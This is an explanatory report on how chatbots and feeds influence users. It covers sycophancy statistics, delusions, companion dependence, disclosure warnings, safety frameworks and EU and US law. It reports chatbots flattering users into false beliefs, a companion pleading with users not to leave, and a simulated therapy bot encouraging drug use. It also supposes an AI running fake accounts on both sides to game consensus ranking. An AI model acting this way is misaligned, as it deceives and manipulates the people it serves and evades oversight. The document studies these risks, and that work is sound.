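The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, was rare, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

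The AI seldom invented falsehoods in the risky conversations. More often it enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected, and the user returned with a bigger claim. People who let the AI make moral judgements or write personal messages for them had nearly always asked it to, and they rarely objected to its answers.

The researchers also looked for signs that these risks had led to actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, because people who regret following advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

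In a separate collection of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users rated the risky ones more favourably than average. Ratings were lower when people had acted against their values, since many of them knew it, but higher than average when people had come to believe something false. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the mistakes that users are least able to notice. In a test on invented conversations, though, Anthropic's own reward model neither favoured nor discouraged risky replies much.

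Among conversations that users rated, risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models changed during that time, but the kind of people who left ratings and their willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed too.

The study used an AI to rate severity on a four-level scale. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, so it could still mistake a moderate case for a severe one. The researchers also looked at each conversation in isolation and could not follow anyone over time.

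### Delusions and cause

For the same reason, transcripts cannot show whether chatbots cause delusions. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press report, says that sycophancy has been tied to some high-profile cases of delusional and suicidal behaviour. But some of the people involved may have been ill already and turned to a chatbot because it would listen.

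Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year, which is a typical estimate, that would be about 250,000 of every billion users each year. Many of them would talk to a chatbot about it. But a chatbot that tells someone with psychosis that the government really is following him could plausibly make his illness worse or delay treatment. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing people whose chatbots agreed with their delusions with similar people who did not use a chatbot or whose chatbots challenged them.

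### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent. The researchers randomly varied whether the 981 participants typed or spoke to ChatGPT, how expressive its voice was, and whether conversations were about personal matters. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

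But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness could have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives better evidence about design, because the researchers varied how strongly an AI behaved as though it wanted a relationship. In the moment, people felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking version than with one that avoided closeness. This advantage faded over repeated sessions, but people's attachment persisted. After a month, the two versions showed no detectable difference in their effects on emotional or social health, and the estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average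 effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations.

So people can remain attached to a companion that no longer cheers them up much, without measurable harm over a month. Effects over a year are less certain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the app for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. However, participants chose how to use the app, and nearly two-thirds did not answer the second survey. An earlier survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social circles, but they might have turned to chatbots because they had few friends.

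Companion chatbots also have benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on most days it was lower among those who had just used the companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews further studies. In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. In another, students given a wellbeing companion for six weeks felt better than students without one. In a third, texting daily with another person worked better than texting with an AI, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. For someone with nobody to text, the comparison with YouTube may be more relevant.

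### Reliance or surrender?

Relying on a better adviser is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues note that children defer to parents and patients to doctors, and that people with satellite navigation lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. A more useful test of lost judgement is therefore whether a person can still notice an AI's errors, disagree with it and stop using it. Counting how often people follow its advice cannot measure lost judgement, because following it is often sensible.

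People can notice that an assistant makes errors without checking every answer. Suppose a woman checks one in ten of her assistant's answers, and 5% of its answers are wrong. Over 100 answers, she has a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the assistant gets worse and 30% are wrong, her chance rises to 97%. She will miss most of the mistakes but will almost certainly discover that the assistant has become unreliable. Spot checks work for sums, train times and tax rules, but not for questions with no correct answer to look up, such as whether to forgive her brother, or for a booking assistant that hides its failures.

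Disagreement is easier to observe. People who repeated that they were leaving when a chatbot pleaded with them to stay passed this part of the test, and so did those who changed their minds after weighing a chatbot's arguments in the investment tasks. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users said they noticed flattery and limited the AI to practical jobs. A man who asks a chatbot who was right in every argument with his wife, and has never rejected its answer, is in a weaker position even if the answers are good.

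Many people can stop using chatbots. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped altogether. Stopping is harder for people who have no one else to turn to. Among the heavily reliant Claude users that Sharma and colleagues describe, about a quarter seemed to have no working support from family, friends or professionals. Some asked the AI whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed when they neared their message limit.

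Even heavy reliance on a chatbot does not always mean handing over one's judgement. A person whose illness makes it hard to plan a morning may have more control over her life with a chatbot's help, and she can still recognise bad advice and refuse it. But she depends on the company that runs the chatbot, which can change its behaviour overnight or withdraw it, as GPT-4o's users discovered. If whole professions came to rely on AI in this way, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin without anyone persuading those professions of anything.

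## What can limit this kind of influence?

Warnings can roughly halve a chatbot's effect on people's opinions if they explain what the chatbot is trying to do. Product changes, company safety rules and laws also offer protection. Most of these measures depend on somebody noticing the influence and being willing to act on it. They would be weaker against a much more capable system, or against an owner with something to hide.

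### Warning people

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Its instructions told it to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. One group received no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

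Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the card. The label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. People who saw the card argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

The remaining 6.3 points are close to the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The card may have worked unusually well because it revealed an order to deceive. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would leave that order out, so the experiment can't show how well a milder card would work. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas a voter who saw such a card might close the window.

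A warning can work without revealing a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short lesson before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. The lesson explained that chatbots can have motives besides accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

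Across two experiments in which people discussed policy or politics with a chatbot, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), or only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics. Some of them also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

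Both trials suggest that people resist more when they think about a chatbot's motives, and that knowing it is a machine is not enough. A school or a phone maker could give a general lesson without the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot. A card relies on the honesty of the company that fills it in, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

People who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it, but neither trial tested this. Warnings made no difference in the *Science Advances* study, in which people wrote essays with help from a biased AI. Warnings may work best when people can tell that they are reading an argument. If an assistant influenced them by choosing which facts to mention, they would have fewer obvious arguments to resist.

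Warnings could also weaken honest persuasion. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether it made people resist accurate corrections, such as those from chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

### Changing the product

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want to see. The experiment by Milli and colleagues suggests that this would make feeds less angry, but partly by removing posts from the other political side. It would give little protection against a system that changed people's tastes, because their answers would reflect their new tastes.

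Another option is to rank posts by agreement between groups that usually disagree. X already does this for Community Notes, which are corrections that users write for other people's posts. Users rate the notes, and software models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the user's usual side matches the side the note appeals to. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval that taking sides doesn't account for, and X displays notes that score highly on it.

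Suppose raters fall into two sides, with $f_u$ equal to +1 and −1, and ignore $\mu$ and $i_u$. If 90% of the first side and 10% of the second find note A helpful, then $i_n$ is 0.5 and $f_n$ is 0.4. If 60% of each side find note B helpful, then $i_n$ is 0.6 and $f_n$ is 0. If 80% of the raters are on the first side, A scores higher than B on a simple average, 74% to 60%, but B scores higher under X's method because its $i_n$ is higher.

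Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by nearly half after a note appeared on it. That is evidence about corrections, and ordering a whole feed this way might work differently. In the nearest test, by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down the feed slightly improved people's feelings towards the other party.

Ranking posts by agreement between opposing sides makes some kinds of manipulation harder, since a crowd of fake accounts that all support one party would gain little. An AI system could get around this by running accounts on both sides, having them disagree for months, and then having them all approve the same post. This ranking also disadvantages true claims that one side rejects.

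Limits on streaks, autoplay and endless feeds reduce the time that software has to influence people. They don't require anyone to judge what is manipulative, so they would keep some of their value against a superintelligence. They would do less against an assistant that can persuade someone in a short conversation. Their effect also depends heavily on whether they are on by default, because few people use the time limits that phones already offer.

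Chatbot companies can also stop training their products on immediate approval, but a partial correction can fail as optimisation gets stronger. In the example from the previous section, a chatbot trained at $\beta = 5$ agreed with a false belief 65% of the time. If the company removes only half of the reward model's extra reward for agreeing, the chatbot agrees 41% of the time. If the company later doubles $\beta$ to train harder, the figure returns to 65%.

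Asking users to judge an AI's advice weeks after they receive it would help when bad advice has visible results, but it would not help much when users come to believe something false and never find out.

### What AI companies promise

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, rated every model on persuasion. A model at the highest risk level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

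In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

The last criterion fits mass influence poorly. The effect of one conversation mostly fades, so it is neither instantaneous nor irreversible in the way the release of a dangerous virus would be. But the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might still be permanent. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no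 longer even listed persuasion among the risks for further research.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. Companies that follow the Code must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines this risk as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Meta, which runs both large social media feeds and a chatbot, declined to sign the Code in 2025.

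In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version (Google, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments to measure this ability, which record people's attitudes, expose them to different degrees of steering by an AI or to no AI, and then check their attitudes and behavior.

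Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a substantial change, so it is unclear whether a model that moves opinions by 13 points in a paid experiment would count. The framework also lets Google conclude that releasing a manipulative model would add little risk if a competitor has already released an equally manipulative one with weak safeguards.

There is a larger gap inside the company. For misuse risks such as manipulation, Google requires the case for adequate safeguards only before external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Those controls might stop a rogue engineer, but they would do little in Kastner's scenario, where the chief executive misuses the AI.

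OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation again. It defines levels of danger for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation. OpenAI says monitoring after release may deal with the risks of manipulation better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI has good reason to monitor its systems after release, because influence depends heavily on how many people a system reaches, which no test before release can measure. But monitoring is much better at catching a customer who runs a propaganda campaign than at detecting a slow change in what all users believe. It also leaves OpenAI to judge its own product. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to concerns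 about hacking.

### European law

The table compares the main EU laws on manipulation and addictive design.

| Law | What it targets | Position in December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI that manipulates people and causes significant harm | Ban has applied since February 2025 | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act | Risks from very large platforms, including addictive design | In force, with cases under way | 6% of worldwide turnover |
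| Digital Fairness Act | Deceptive and addictive design in consumer services | Proposed in November 2026 | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The AI Act's ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not require intent, because it covers systems that have this effect as well as those intended to have it. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

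The therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation, which learned to encourage drug use among vulnerable people, would probably meet these conditions if a company released it. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by 90 seconds probably would not, because the harm is too small. The hardest case is a system that slightly shifts a whole country's opinions, because the total effect could be serious even though no single person suffered significant harm.

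The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. Within four months, TikTok had withdrawn the rewards in the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring them back. This is the clearest example of a regulator getting a reward design removed.

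Cases about core features have moved more slowly. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. In July it said similar features on Facebook and Instagram, including infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations, might break the law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Companies can respond to preliminary findings and offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

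The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. The experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and X suggest that this would have little effect on users' politics.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover every business with an online interface. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), it would forbid designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Regulators would not have to show significant harm, so breaches would be easier to prove than under the AI Act. But as a consumer law, it is poorly suited to limiting political influence. The Commission had also considered a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not include one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its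 Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that it is still an open question how well the proposal would protect people dealing with AI agents.

For adults, the proposal would require an off switch for features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament want addictive features to be off by default. One of them, Kathleen Van Brempt, says in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that a switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user. Few people use the time limits on their phones, which supports her view.

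The Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law came into force.

### American law

In the United States, much of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over the design of the apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

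These sums are small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. The Los Angeles verdict matters more as a sign that juries may treat endless scrolling and autoplay as product defects. It is weaker as scientific evidence, because a jury decides whether the app more likely than not caused one person's harm, and we can infer little from that about the average user.

States have also passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's took effect in January 2026 and has similar rules, with reminders every three hours for minors. An earlier draft of the California law would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed the ban. Washington State's law, which takes effect in January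 2027, restricts techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot.

The reminders are probably the least useful part of these laws, because the label had little effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Washington's restriction addresses the problem more directly, since it covers the emotional pressure that De Freitas and colleagues found users faced when they said goodbye.

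### Proving manipulation

Courts and regulators often have to show that a system changed someone's decision. Suppose 40% of people support a policy without talking to a chatbot and 50% support it after talking to one. The chatbot must have changed the answers of at least ten people in every hundred, but nobody can tell which ones. If one of them sues, the company can reply that she would have supported the policy anyway.

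A permanent experiment would make population-wide effects easier to prove. A platform could keep a random group of users on a simple feed or an unmodified assistant and compare their beliefs with everyone else's each year. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in Kalla's experiment. A platform with a billion users could supply that many, but outsiders would have to run the surveys if its owner was suspected of the influence. Even then, the comparison would miss influence that spread from one group to the other.

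Another approach is to regulate conflicts of interest, which doesn't require anyone to prove manipulation. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, points out that AI agents and chatbots have no legal duty of loyalty to their users, and wants laws that require these systems to act in users' best interests. Lawyers and financial advisers often have such duties. If an adviser takes a secret commission, the client can challenge the adviser without proving that the commission changed the advice.

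A duty to serve users' interests would suit assistants well, because their influence comes from trust. Auditors can check compliance with a ban on undisclosed payments for recommendations. The ban would do less about an AI with goals of its own, because there would be no payment to find. The duty also raises the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe, because someone has to decide whether a person's interests are those she has now or those she might come to have.

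### Suppressing honest arguments

Broad rules against manipulation could cover much ordinary persuasion. Health campaigns use fear, charities use sympathetic stories, and politicians choose the facts that suit them. A government could also apply such rules to its critics by calling them manipulative. The AI Act's ban applies only under demanding conditions, which reduces this danger but also makes the ban harder to enforce.

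Software that screened messages for manipulation would face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a filter catches 95% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If one message in 200 is manipulative, the filter flags 475 manipulative messages and 1,990 honest ones out of every 100,000, so about four in five of its warnings are false. Users would soon ignore the warnings. If the filter deleted flagged messages automatically, users would lose many honest arguments.

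A better filter would make fewer mistakes, but if it judged messages one at a time, it would still miss manipulation by selection. In the earlier example of the voter who fears burglary, every report she sees is true. To detect the manipulation, the filter would need information about what the other software had left out, and a superintelligence might find patterns of selection that a weaker filter could not recognise.

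People who use filters also have to trust whoever runs them. A filter that reads all of a person's messages and decides which ones reach her has as much power over what she sees as the feed it protects her from. Its owner could quietly hide criticism of itself. Using several filters from competing companies would help if they did not all depend on the same model, because disagreement between them could expose a biased one.

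Dividing control over feeds reduces the need to trust any one owner. Bluesky, a social network, lets users choose among ranking algorithms that other people have built. An AI that controlled one of these algorithms could steer only the people who had chosen that algorithm, and they could switch to another without losing their friends or followers. But most people tend to keep the default, so whoever sets it would still have much of the influence.
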